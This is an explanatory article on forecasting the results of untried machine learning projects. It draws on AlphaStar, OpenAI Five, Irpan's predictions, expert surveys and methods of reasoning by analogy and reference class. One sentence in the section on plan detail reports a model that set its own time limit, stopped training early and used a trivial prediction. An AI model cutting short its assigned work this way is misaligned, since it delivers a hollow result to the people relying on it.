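# Predicting the outcomes of untried machine learning projects from completed ones

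## What is being predicted, and what makes it hard?

Machine learning is the branch of computing in which a program learns a skill from data or practice instead of following hand-written rules. Much of the work in the field consists of experiments in which a team chooses a method, runs it on computers for anything from a few minutes to several months, and then finds out how good the result is. An untried project is a specific plan, not yet carried out by anyone, to build or train such a program. Since carrying it out takes time and money, people want to know beforehand how it is likely to go, and they often reason from projects that others have finished.

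Researchers need such forecasts when they choose their next experiment. Many ideas look promising and then fail. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) points out that the only sure way to test an idea is to implement it, so the failures use up a lot of labour and computing time. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, adds that a researcher who can predict a result accurately does not need to run the experiment, and can save computing time for experiments whose results are in doubt.

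Research funders also judge plans before they are tried. DARPA, which funds research for the US military, asks the eight questions in the *Heilmeier Catechism* about every proposed programme. The list goes back to George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977.

People who forecast overall AI progress face the same problem on a larger scale. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes plausible scenarios for 2030 that range from a plateau near present abilities to a dramatic acceleration. These scenarios differ largely in whether training runs that nobody has yet attempted will succeed.

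### How a system learns

Most current systems are neural networks, which combine many simple calculations and whose output depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Training a network means giving it examples or letting it practise, and changing the parameters a little after each round so that it makes fewer mistakes. The parameters store what the network has learned, but a programmer can't easily work out what it can do by inspecting them.

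A system's training compute is the total arithmetic used in this process, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, is that of the language model Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. If all eight billion people on Earth each did one sum a second, they would need about two billion years to match it. Because the numbers are so large, researchers usually compare projects by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or one order of magnitude every 17 months (Epoch AI, 2026). Training costs have grown about 3.5-fold a year.

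A game-playing system can learn in several ways. In imitation learning, training adjusts the system's parameters until its moves resemble those in recordings of human matches. In reinforcement learning, the system acts by trial and error, and training makes behaviour that earns a reward, such as a point for a win, more frequent. Self-play is reinforcement learning against copies of the system itself, so the opposition gets harder as the system improves. One project can combine all three, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II.

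A language model learns from text by predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of writing. Further training turns it into an assistant such as ChatGPT. Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them.

### Four questions about one plan

Suppose a laboratory plans to train a system to play a newly released team strategy game. The system will first imitate 100,000 recorded human matches, then improve by self-play until a fixed budget of training compute runs out. "Will it work?" could mean at least four things. The table compares one forecaster's answers with an invented outcome.

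| Question | The forecaster expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Does it work at all? | The system learns to beat the game's built-in computer opponents | It does |
| What score does it reach? | Better than half of ranked human players | Better than 95% of them |
| When does it get there? | Within a year | After two and a half years |
| What does the success lead to? | The game's maker sells it as a practice partner | It costs too much to run, and nobody outside the laboratory uses it |

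This forecaster was right that the method would work, but too cautious about the score and too optimistic about the date and the use. The accuracy of the forecast therefore depends on which row is being judged.

The questions also build on one another, so the probability of "success" can vary widely with how it is defined. Suppose the system has an 80% chance of learning to play, a 50% chance of reaching professional standard if it learns, and a 50% chance of doing so within a year if it ever does. The chance of a professional-standard player within a year is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 20%. Two people who agree on all these estimates could still put the chance of "success" at 80% and 20% because they mean different outcomes.

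In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working machine learning programs, and five models were asked to predict the score after each change. Here too, the models were better at predicting whether a change would improve or worsen the score than by how much. For example, one proposal was to give a program that estimates New York taxi fares the distance from each pick-up and drop-off point to the airports. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the five predictors, forecast an improvement of 0.18 standard deviations, measured against the spread of results on that task. The actual improvement was 0.43.

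A system's score is an even weaker guide to its consequences, because those depend on what other people do. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that benchmark results do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. Their examples include medicine, where AI systems have given more accurate diagnoses than doctors in some simulated settings but lacked the reliability and consistency that real clinics require. They add that the effect of a given level of ability on society depends on where and how people deploy it and how others respond. An expert in training methods may know very little about how people will use a system or respond to it.

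In its list of questions for applicants, DARPA asks separately why they think their approach will be successful, what the mid-term and final "exams" will be, how long the work will take, and what difference success would make. These four questions correspond closely to the four rows of the table. The others deal with aims, current practice, risks and cost.

### Forecasts as probabilities

A plan can turn out in several ways, so a useful answer to any of these questions is a probability forecast, which gives the probability of an event that somebody can later check. For example, a forecaster might give a 30% chance that the system will beat a professional team in a public match before the end of next year. A statement like "The approach has real potential" can't be checked this way, because no result could count against it.

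Forecasters often start from a base rate, which is the share of similar past cases (the reference class) that had the outcome in question. In experiments by Bansal and colleagues, the model Kimi K3 was asked for changes that would improve a program's score, and 52% of its proposals did so. A forecaster who knows only that the next such proposal comes from Kimi K3 should start near 52%. For proposals from another model, Claude Fable 5.1, the share was 88%. The choice of reference class can therefore change the forecast a lot before anyone looks at the proposal itself.

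Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of ten projects a 70% chance of success and seven succeed, the forecasts match the success rate exactly. But with only ten projects, even if each really has a 70% chance and they succeed or fail independently, exactly seven will succeed only about 27% of the time. Five or fewer will succeed about 15% of the time, so five successes would be rather weak evidence against the forecaster.

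Good calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful for choosing projects. Suppose one forecaster gives each of ten projects a 70% chance of success, and seven succeed. A second forecaster gives those seven 100% and the other three 0%. Both are perfectly calibrated on these ten projects, but only the second forecaster's predictions would help a funder with money for five projects decide which to pick. Probabilities also let us measure how surprising a result was, using a quantity called surprisal, which is higher the less likely the forecaster thought the result was.

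### Where the uncertainty comes from

An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand before it is built, but no comparable calculation exists for most new machine learning methods, because nobody understands well enough how training produces a skill. Bengio and colleagues conclude that even developers often find it difficult to predict how and why their models acquire new capabilities. They use the term "emergent capabilities" for abilities that arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the set-up.

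A predictor can know exactly what change is planned without knowing the mechanism by which it will affect the score. Bansal and colleagues asked the model GPT-6 Astra for a plausible change that would make a dog-breed recognition program worse. It proposed making the penalty on large parameter values ten times stronger at an early stage of training. Claude Opus 5.5 also predicted harm, a drop of 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00. Both models had the program's complete code, and Opus 5.5 also had the exact code of the change, so missing details of the plan cannot explain the error. Some of the gain may have been luck, but the likelier explanation is that neither model could work out how the early penalty would affect later training.

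Most plans are much less complete than that. In November 2025 Elon Musk proposed a match in 2026 between Grok 5, a model that his company xAI was developing, and the best human team at League of Legends, a video game for two teams of five. Under his conditions, reported in VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok*, Grok 5 would see the game only through a camera pointed at the monitor, and would react and click no faster than a human. The reigning world champions, T1, accepted at once, though Sheep Esports noted that the date and the line-up were still unclear. Grok 5 had not been released, and Financial News' *Faker, Let's Compete* (2025) gave its expected launch as the first quarter of 2026. Musk also said it was designed to play any game by reading the instructions and experimenting. That could mean a dozen practice games or ten million, and the difference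 would probably affect the result more than the camera does. A forecaster has to guess such details or give a separate probability for each version of the plan.

The open details matter less when the plan is more precise. In a separate test on three tasks, Bansal and colleagues had two models each implement the same ideas. For 58 of 66 ideas, the two results were within a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, and 25 pairs had identical scores. Ideas that specified exact settings gave the same result whichever model wrote the code. The large differences came from ideas that left real choices open, such as which extra data to use, and from implementations that failed. In one kind of failure, a model set its own time limit, stopped before training had finished and used a trivial prediction instead. These were small programs with short instructions, and a plan for a year's work by a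 large team leaves far more undecided.

Even when the plan is complete, chance affects the result. Training usually begins from random parameter values and takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same plan can end with different scores. In reinforcement learning the effect can build up, because early luck influences what the system practises later. Repeating the run shows how much the scores vary. This is easy for a program that trains in ten minutes, but seldom practical for a leading general-purpose system, which Bengio and colleagues estimate costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch. Researchers often skip the repeats even in small studies. Bansal and colleagues, for example, ran each idea in their main collection once, so part of every change they recorded may be noise.

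The remaining uncertainty is about what the team will do if its first attempt fails, as first attempts often do. It may find the fault, change the method and try again, or it may run out of money and move on. Suppose each attempt at the game-playing system has a 40% chance of success. A team that stops after one attempt succeeds 40% of the time. A team prepared to make three attempts would succeed 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, of the time if the attempts were independent. But the attempts share a basic method, and a deep flaw in it would make all three fail, so the true figure is somewhere between 40% and 78%. An outsider who can't tell which kind of team this is has to average over the two, so news about the laboratory's budget can change the forecast as much as news about the method.

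## What did AlphaStar achieve, and who saw it coming?

DeepMind's attempt to master StarCraft II is a good case for studying forecasts because the lab announced its goal years before it had a strong player, and several people predicted how long it would take.

StarCraft II is a war game made by Blizzard. In its usual competitive form, two players each begin with a small base and a few workers, who gather resources to pay for buildings and armies. A player who loses every building loses the game. Each player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and need different tactics. There are no turns, and players see only what is near their own units, so they have to scout to learn what the opponent is building. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019), in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, put the number of possible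 choices at each step at about 10^26. A typical game lasts ten minutes and contains thousands of actions, and only the final result shows whether they were good. Earlier programs had not beaten even strong casual players, although some made tens of thousands of actions a minute or viewed the whole map at once.

### How AlphaStar learned

DeepMind first trained one network for each race to imitate humans, using 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22%. Each network learned to predict the player's next action: its type, the units that carried it out, its target, and the wait before the following action. The network also received a summary of the player's strategy, including the first 20 buildings and units, which helped it reproduce many different openings. A last round of imitation used 16,000 winning games by very strong players. Before any training through play, these networks did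 better than 84% of people on Blizzard's ladder, the online system that matches and ranks players.

Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. DeepMind still used the human recordings at this stage, penalising a network for straying far from the imitator's choices and, in some games, giving it extra reward for following an opening taken from a human player. Without such help, a network that has learned to fight with ground units may never learn to use aircraft, because its first clumsy attempts at building them make it lose. Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect in shorter test runs, on one map and with one race. A network that learned without human data reached a rating of 149, well below the 418 of the game's built-in "very easy" opponent. Imitation alone reached 936, and reinforcement learning with full use of the human data reached 1,540.

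A network that practises only against the latest copy of itself can also keep changing strategy without getting better overall. StarCraft strategies can beat one another in a circle, like rock, paper and scissors, and the network can forget how to beat the ones it has stopped using. A common remedy is to practise against a mixture of all earlier versions, but DeepMind's October post, also called *AlphaStar* (2019), reports that even this did not produce strong players.

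DeepMind's answer was to train a league of 12 networks at once. Three "main agents", one for each race, were trained to beat every player in the league. Three "main exploiters" played only against the main agents, to expose their weaknesses, and six "league exploiters" were trained to find strategies that would beat the whole league. DeepMind added frozen copies of each network to the league during training, so it had almost 900 players by the end.

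Main agents played about half their games against old opponents, mostly the difficult ones. If x is an agent's chance of beating a given opponent, the chance of being matched with that opponent was proportional to (1 − x)^p, so a larger p meant more games against the hardest players. Suppose an agent beats one opponent 90% of the time and another 50% of the time. It meets the harder one five times as often with p = 1, and 25 times as often with p = 2. In the test runs, adding both kinds of exploiter raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,824.

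### The matches and the ladder

An early version of AlphaStar beat the professional Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018. After another week of training, it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz by the same score. DeepMind kept both matches secret until a broadcast on 24 January 2019. TLO specialises in Zerg and had to play as Protoss, but MaNa was among the ten strongest Protoss players in the world, according to DeepMind's January announcement, *AlphaStar* (2019). Both men said the program had surprised them.

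MaNa played one more game during the broadcast and beat a prototype that had to move a camera around the map, as people do. The prototype had trained for only seven days, but DeepMind's internal ratings had placed it above 7,000, almost level with a version that didn't need the camera. MaNa won by repeatedly landing a few units in the prototype's base, which made it march its whole army back and forth. One game is little evidence of average strength, but MaNa found a weakness that wasn't apparent from the prototype's high rating against other programs.

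The version DeepMind published in October 2019 played under much stricter conditions, partly in response to complaints that the first matches had been unfair.

| | December 2018 | October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Races | Protoss against Protoss | All three, in every pairing |
| Maps | One | Four |
| View | Everything its units could see, at once | A movable camera |
| Speed | About 280 actions a minute on average, with bursts faster than either professional's | At most 22 actions in five seconds |
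| League training | 14 days | 44 days |
| Opponents | Two professionals | Ladder players, in anonymous games |
| Result | Won all ten games | Above 99.8% of ranked players |

On the European ladder, which had about 90,000 ranked players, the three final agents placed on average in the top 0.15%, with roughly 135 people above them. In their last 30 games each, the Protoss agent won 25 and the Terran and Zerg agents won 18 each. The Protoss agent was the best of these October agents, with a rating of 6,275. DeepMind also tested its rating formula on recent games by TLO, a professional who had lost 5–0 in December, and got a slightly higher rating of 6,334. His loss is consistent with that rating because in December he was playing outside his speciality against a program with fewer limits. Vinyals and colleagues also point out that anonymous games don't directly measure how easily an opponent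 could exploit AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly.

A few days later, at Blizzard's convention BlizzCon, AlphaStar played five exhibition games against Joona "Serral" Sotala, the 2018 world champion. By spectators' accounts, it won four. It played three of the five as Protoss, its best race. It lost its one game as Terran, where it kept building units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack while Serral's late-game army destroyed them. Serral reportedly had neither his own equipment nor his usual key settings, a serious handicap in a game that depends on speed, so the score is weak evidence that AlphaStar was the better player.

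### Alex Irpan's predictions

Alex Irpan, a machine learning researcher who had worked on robot grasping, made a series of predictions about StarCraft and later checked them. He made the earliest in 2016, shortly after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, in a conversation about how soon human-level AI would arrive. Irpan said that he would seriously revise his view of the pace of progress if DeepMind beat a StarCraft II professional within a year. He expected it to take five to ten years, and it took just under three. The only record of this forecast is his own later account, *An Overdue Post on AlphaStar, Part 2*, written in February 2019, but he had little reason to invent a forecast that turned out to be wrong.

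Others made similar estimates after the project began. In August 2017 the StarCraft AI researcher David Churchill told Wired he guessed that a program would need five more years to beat a human. He added that many experts had given Go about as long just before AlphaGo appeared. AlphaStar beat a human 16 months later. Also in August 2017, Irpan (2017) wrote in *Emergency Post Because OpenAI Just Revealed Their Dota 2 1v1 Bot* that current approaches could not solve StarCraft and that researchers needed new ideas to reach even a competent level.

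By January 2019 Irpan was expecting some result, since DeepMind had published progress reports for years. He was still surprised by how strong AlphaStar was, and by how much of that strength came from imitation. An imitator's small mistakes lead it into positions that the human players it copies seldom reached. It has fewer examples to follow there, so it makes larger mistakes. If it goes wrong with a small probability ε at each of T steps and never recovers, every step after the first error is bad. The expected number of bad steps is then about εT²/2, so a game ten times as long can have a hundred times as many. Irpan had not expected imitation to work at all in StarCraft, because a game involves thousands of decisions, compared with at most 200 to 250 moves in Go. Yet the first imitator reached Gold, the third-lowest of the game's seven leagues.

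The formula describes a worst case, and Irpan's explanation was that imitation can do better on real data. A huge collection of games by players of varied ability contains many mistakes and recoveries, and an imitator can learn the recoveries. This is plausible, though games by weak players can't have been essential, since the October version copied only the top 22% of players and reached a higher level.

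Irpan also drew a general lesson about large reinforcement learning projects. Those he knew of had either failed completely or become very good with enough computing, with few stalling in between. He suggested that better methods mostly multiply the speed of learning. Below some speed there is no visible progress, but once a system learns at all, more training improves it further. AlphaStar seemed to fit this pattern. It took almost three years of research to beat TLO, then only seven more days of training to beat MaNa. The evidence for this lesson is weaker than it looks, because laboratories have less reason to publicise projects that stall halfway, and outsiders may not hear about them.

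Irpan made two predictions for the following year. If DeepMind took away the view of the whole map but added no other restriction, AlphaStar would be able to beat any professional in a best-of-five series, with any pairing of races and on any set of maps. If DeepMind also capped AlphaStar's speed, he thought this was less likely, but still "at least over 50%". He saw no reason the method would not extend to other races and maps, and he expected DeepMind to fix the weakness MaNa had found. He also thought that a league under a tighter speed cap would, given time, find other strategies that worked.

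In July 2019 Irpan went further, writing that he expected AlphaStar to beat everyone in its upcoming anonymous games in Europe. Blizzard's *DeepMind Research on Ladder* had told players that "experimental versions" of AlphaStar would soon play these games against people who agreed to take part. In November, after the results were out, Irpan's *Brief Update on AlphaStar Predictions* called his prediction "rather decidedly wrong". He had taken Blizzard's notice as a sign that the result was already certain, because DeepMind had usually announced things only when it was very confident of them. He now thought that DeepMind had disclosed the test partly for legal reasons, and had been confident only that AlphaStar was worth testing.

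In an invented example, a forecaster starts with a 50% chance that DeepMind's program can beat everyone. If DeepMind would arrange a televised match 90% of the time when its program is that good and 10% of the time when it isn't, news of a match should raise the forecast to 90%. DeepMind runs a ladder test, however, to find out how good the program is. If it would run one 90% of the time when the program is that good and 80% of the time when it isn't, news of a ladder test should raise the forecast only to 53%.

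DeepMind's public remarks had earlier misled people in the other direction. According to the timeline in AI Impacts' *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, project co-lead Oriol Vinyals told an audience on 3 November 2018 that it was "still a bit early in the research" for a match that day. AlphaStar beat TLO 39 days later.

The February forecast still had three months to run when Irpan wrote his update. The speed cap had made the first version irrelevant. He lowered the second only slightly, from about 55% to 45%, although the program was still losing games to professionals. The new figure assumed that DeepMind was still working on AlphaStar, which he was unsure about. DeepMind indicated at about this time that it might stop there, and no later demonstration showed that AlphaStar could beat any professional. The agents had still been improving, from the top 0.5% of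 players after 27 days of league training to the top 0.15% after 44. Irpan's lesson about reinforcement learning may therefore be true but not have helped him predict the date, since a project that needs more computing to become very good also needs a team willing to pay for it.

Irpan thought that Go had also misled people about what a very strong StarCraft player would look like. A Go program can surpass people only by finding better moves, and strong Go programs have taught human players new ones. StarCraft also requires fast, precise execution, so a program can win with mediocre decisions that it executes very well. Training rewards these wins as much as wins from good strategy. Many observers thought that AlphaStar won this way and had clear gaps in its knowledge of the game.

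The test runs partly support this view. When Vinyals and colleagues removed the speed limit, the agents' rating fell from 1,540 to 1,392, perhaps because they spent their training perfecting small fights and learned fewer strategies. Halving the limit hardly changed the rating. Irpan had guessed in February that AlphaStar might be relying too much on speed, and that a tighter limit would force it to learn something new. But these ratings come from games against other programs, and MaNa's win in January had shown that such ratings can differ widely from results against people.

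### The 2016 expert survey

In 2016 the research group AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when various tasks would become feasible. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do the task in less than a year if it chose to. One task was to beat the best human StarCraft II players at least half the time, given a video of the screen. The median answers were a 10% chance within two years, 50% within five and 90% within ten.

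AlphaStar beat TLO and MaNa a little over two years after the survey. If those wins met the survey's condition, they came when the median respondent would have given the task only slightly more than a 10% chance of being done, and the experts look too cautious. If they didn't, the task was still not done after five years, which is unsurprising for something given a 50% chance by then.

People who checked the survey's forecasts in early 2023 first counted the task as achieved, then changed their verdict. The objection was that "the best human players" must include the champions, and AlphaStar had beaten Serral only when he was playing under a handicap. AlphaStar also received lists of units and their properties from the game, whereas the survey had specified video. The reply was that DeepMind had chosen to slow AlphaStar down, that a faster version might well beat anyone, and that a laboratory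 could probably train another network to read the screen. AlphaStar did not do the task as literally worded. It is harder to settle whether a leading laboratory could have done it within a year, because nobody publicly tried.

### OpenAI's surprise at its own system

The people building a system can be wrong about it too. OpenAI Five was OpenAI's program for playing Dota 2, a battle game between two teams of five. It used no recordings of human games, and learned by self-play from random starting values, playing 180 years of games a day. Its learning algorithm was a scaled-up version of an existing one.

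A game of Dota 2 lasts about 45 minutes, and the program makes about 20,000 moves for each character, compared with about 150 in a game of Go. An action may not bring a benefit until much later, so the program has to plan over a long period, which researchers call a long time horizon. OpenAI (2018) wrote that researchers, "including ourselves", had generally believed that long time horizons would need fundamentally new advances, such as hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a task into smaller goals. But OpenAI's results suggested that researchers had underestimated existing algorithms, at least when those algorithms ran at sufficient scale and had a reasonable way of exploring.

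The horizon depends on γ, a number slightly below 1. Training multiplies a reward's value by γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.998, a reward loses half its value after about 346 steps, or 46 seconds at OpenAI Five's rate of about 7.5 actions a second. OpenAI raised γ to 0.9997 during training, which lengthened this half-life to about 2,310 steps, or five minutes. The longest half-life in the paper that introduced the algorithm was half a second.

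OpenAI's staff misjudged the matches as well as the method. In June 2018 they arranged practice games against an amateur team and a semi-professional team, ranked in about the 93rd and 99th percentiles of players, and expected OpenAI Five to lose badly. It won two of its first three games against each. They then hoped it would beat top professionals that August, but it lost. On 13 April 2019 it beat the world champions. *Dota 2 with large scale deep reinforcement learning* (2019), OpenAI's paper on the completed system, attributes the win to existing techniques at very large scale and ten months of training.

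In his 2017 post, Irpan also guessed correctly that OpenAI's earlier program, which played a one-against-one version of Dota 2, earned rewards for intermediate successes such as kills. He thought learning from wins and losses alone was barely possible. OpenAI later tried it, and the program reached semi-professional level, though training took about ten times as long.

His broader claim in that post, that Dota 2 and StarCraft both needed new ideas, turned out differently for each game. OpenAI beat the Dota 2 champions without a fundamental advance, though with simplified rules and a limited choice of characters. DeepMind found many existing reinforcement learning methods ineffective in StarCraft, and built the league because ordinary self-play was not enough.

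## How does a finished project become a probability for a new one?

A forecaster who knows how AlphaStar and OpenAI Five turned out still has to decide what those results imply for the next plan. In the earlier example, a laboratory plans to train a system for a new team strategy game. AlphaStar, an obvious project to reason from, is the source project, and the planned system is the target project.

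### What makes a comparison strong

Paul Bartha's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) gives a simple form for such arguments. The premises are that the source is similar to the target in certain known respects and that the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target also has that feature, or a similar one. The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true, so we have to judge how strongly they support it. The table lays out the argument for the two game-playing projects.

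| | AlphaStar (source) | Planned system (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity | Began by imitating human players | Will do the same |
| Similarity | Improved by playing against other versions of itself | Will do the same |
| Difference | 971,000 recorded games | 100,000 recorded matches |
| Difference | One player on each side | A team on each side |
| Outcome | Rated above 99.8% of ranked players | Also very strong? |

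One old way to judge such a table is to count its rows. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of ten known properties, the probability that they agree in another is 0.9. Bartha points out that there is no fixed way to count properties. An advocate of the analogy could split "imitates humans" into three similarities, because AlphaStar copied people's openings, targets and timing. The listed properties also aren't a random sample, because an advocate will pick out similarities and a critic will pick out differences. The presentation of an analogy is therefore "always partisan".

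Greater similarity can even weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which gives some reason to think that simple life could exist on Mars. This argument is stronger for the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than for Mars today, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder. The same can be true of game-playing systems. AlphaStar received a reward only at the end of each game. A project that added rewards during the game would resemble AlphaStar less but would probably be easier, since OpenAI's one-against-one Dota 2 program learned much more slowly from wins and losses alone.

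In *By Parallel Reasoning*, Bartha (2009) proposes that a good analogy must identify a clear relationship in the source that could also hold elsewhere. The shared features must therefore be connected to the outcome in the source, and there must be no known critical difference that would break that connection in the target.

DeepMind's test runs suggest that AlphaStar's success depended partly on human data, since the network that learned without it did very badly. AlphaStar had 971,000 human matches, so 100,000 may not be enough for the new project. The method also might not teach teammates to cooperate. OpenAI Five partly answers both doubts, because it mastered a five-a-side game without any human recordings, though only after very long training. The laboratory's budget therefore now looks more important than anything in the table.

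A good analogy may show only that a hypothesis deserves investigation, which Bartha distinguishes from giving it some degree of probability. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, including colour and a crooked path. Pointed metal attracted the laboratory kind, so he suggested that it might attract lightning too, and wrote "Let the experiment be made." Franklin could justify a test without a percentage, but a funder choosing between ten expensive plans needs one, and a single success like AlphaStar can't show whether similar plans work 30% or 90% of the time.

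No general rule turns a list of similarities into a percentage. The philosopher John Norton argues that there can't be one, because each analogy rests on facts specific to its subject, and Bartha (2020) agrees that there is no universal formal scheme. Forecasters have instead developed procedures, which they can judge by how often their forecasts are right.

### Counting similar cases

The best-known procedure is reference class forecasting. In *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) argued that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, neglecting past statistics and basing their predictions on the plan itself and on scenarios of how it will unfold. Kahneman and Lovallo called this the inside view and blamed it for overly optimistic forecasts. The alternative, the outside view, is to find a class of similar cases and look at how they turned out. When a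 case has unusual features, the procedure Collins describes in *The outside view* is to start with the forecast from the reference class and adjust it cautiously.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had seen the difference in his own work, as Green and Armstrong (2004) recount in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting*. He was on a small team designing a school course on decision making, and asked each member how long they would need to prepare a proposal for the ministry. The answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked one member, who had long experience of such projects, to think of similar teams. The man recalled that about 40% had given up and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought the present team was probably below average, and the project ended up taking eight years.

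The experienced member knew the relevant statistics, yet his first estimate was no higher than 30 months. He used the statistics only when asked for them. This is one anecdote, but Buehler, Griffin and Ross found a similar effect on a smaller scale in an experiment that Green and Armstrong also describe. Buehler and his colleagues asked 123 people when they would finish a computer assignment, and most estimates were too optimistic. The share who finished before their own estimated date was twice as large among people who had first recalled similar tasks.

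Planners have adopted the method for large public works. According to Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006), it was developed in a study of inaccurate demand forecasts for such projects, and the American Planning Association endorsed it in 2005. Britain requires it for transport projects.

Someone forecasting a machine learning project may find only five close cases, while a road planner can often find dozens of earlier roads. Suppose three of the five projects succeeded. The base rate is 60%, but if the true chance of success were only 30%, five independent projects would still produce three or more successes about 16% of the time. If it were 85%, they would produce three or fewer about 16% of the time. The forecaster can therefore conclude little more than that the chance is probably between 30% and 85%. Adding 50 less similar cases would reduce the effect of luck,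 but those projects might have succeeded or failed for reasons that don't apply to the new one.

### Asking experts for their analogies

The forecasting researchers Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong tried to improve forecasts based on a few cases by controlling how experts use them. They suspected that people who forecast by analogy find one case that supports their opinion and stop looking. For example, when the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery in Maine, its officials relied on the British port of Milford Haven as the most comparable site. Two other researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been open long enough to prove it was safe. Ten years later, a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

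In Green and Armstrong's structured analogies procedure, an administrator writes a short description of the target situation and recruits experts. Each expert lists as many similar situations as possible, notes the similarities and differences, and rates each one's similarity to the target from 0 to 10. The expert also says which possible outcome of the target best matches what happened in each analogy. The administrator then derives the forecast using a rule fixed in advance. Green and Armstrong used the outcome matched to the highest-rated analogy.

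They tested this on eight real conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute, a hostile takeover and a quarrel between two countries over a dam. They disguised the conflicts that had already happened and threw out answers from experts who recognised them. Each conflict had between three and six possible outcomes, so guessing at random would have been right 28% of the time.

| Source of the forecast | Share correct |
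|---|---|
| Random guessing | 28% |
| Experts' unaided judgement | 32% |
| Experts' own forecasts after listing analogies | 42% |
| Outcome of the analogy rated most similar | 46% |
| The same rule, for experts with at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest | 60% |

Green and Armstrong (2007) published the test, with the same main results, in *Structured analogies for forecasting*. The rule did better than unaided judgement in seven of the eight conflicts. It also did better than the experts' own use of their analogies. In 22 cases, an expert's forecast contradicted the analogies he or she had just listed. Those forecasts were right 25% of the time, while the rule, applied to the same lists, was right 45% of the time. Neither long experience in conflict management nor discussing the problem with colleagues helped.

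The comparison has weaknesses. Green and Armstrong did not assign experts to the methods at random. They also counted experts as "unaided" if they had been asked for analogies but couldn't think of any, so the two groups may have differed in what they knew. The 60% figure comes from only 23 forecasts, about three for each conflict. Earlier evidence was mixed. In a 1993 marketing study, a procedure for forecasting sales from past promotions did no better than an expert buyer.

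### One case or many

The rule that did best on the conflicts used only the closest analogy. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of combining all 210 of the experts' analogies, and these were right only 39% or 40% of the time. This seems to favour using a single well-chosen source project.

Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, reached the opposite conclusion in two business settings. In a study of private-equity investments, forming a reference class worked better than using a few analogies the decision maker already knew. McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, from a series that Lovallo co-wrote, describes a similar experiment. Members of a private-equity company forecast the return on a current investment by working through its key steps. The median forecast was about 50%. They then compared the investment with whole categories of similar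 ones and found that their forecast was more than double the return on the most similar investments. This suggests that they were too optimistic, though only the investment's eventual return could show it.

Their second study tested actual forecasts of film revenue. According to *Deciding How to Decide* (Courtney, Lovallo and Clarke, 2013), ordinary filmgoers read a short description of each of 19 films and rated its similarity to earlier releases. The forecast was the average revenue of the earlier films, weighted by similarity. On average, it was twice as accurate as forecasts from expert opinion and standard regression, a statistical method that predicts revenue from features such as budget. The method worked particularly well for identifying films that would earn little.

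In the McKinsey interview *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Lovallo recalls offering the method to the head of a film studio, who said he sometimes based a forecast on one earlier film and never on more than two. The studio head declined because he would be in the job for only a few years and didn't want evidence that he should have chosen differently.

The two sets of results can both be right. A studio can compare a new film with 40 others on a single scale, money, and averaging partly cancels out unusual hits and flops. The conflict experts supplied only about two analogies per forecast, so combining them often meant adding a poor match to a good one. With only eight conflicts, the gap between 46% and 40% may also be due to chance. Someone predicting the outcome of an untried machine learning project usually has few close cases, and these differ in many ways, so their position is more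 like the conflict experts' than the studio's.

### Weighing cases by similarity

Green and Armstrong's rule picks one outcome without giving a probability, but the experts' similarity ratings can supply one. In a completed questionnaire about the hostile takeover, an expert rated the similarity of a bank takeover at 8, a merger of government agencies at 4, and a merger of two facilities at 3. Each analogy pointed to a different outcome, and dividing the ratings by their total of 15 gives those outcomes probabilities of 53%, 27% and 20%.

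The economists Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler (2006), in *Empirical Similarity*, set out the general formula:

p = sum(sᵢ × yᵢ) / sum(sᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the outcome of past case i, and sᵢ is its similarity to the new case. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, p is the probability of success. If y is a quantity such as film revenue, the same formula predicts the quantity. Gilboa and his co-authors showed that a forecaster whose predictions satisfy certain consistency conditions must be using a formula of this kind. In *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (2010), they proposed the formula as a definition of probability.

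Reference class forecasting is the special case that gives every project in the class a weight of 1 and all others a weight of 0. Reasoning from one source project puts all the weight on that project, so the probability p can only be 0% or 100%.

In an invented example, two analysts use the same five past projects to judge the plan for the team strategy game. The first gives high weights to projects that involved a similar game. The second thinks budget matters more and gives high weights to projects with similar budgets.

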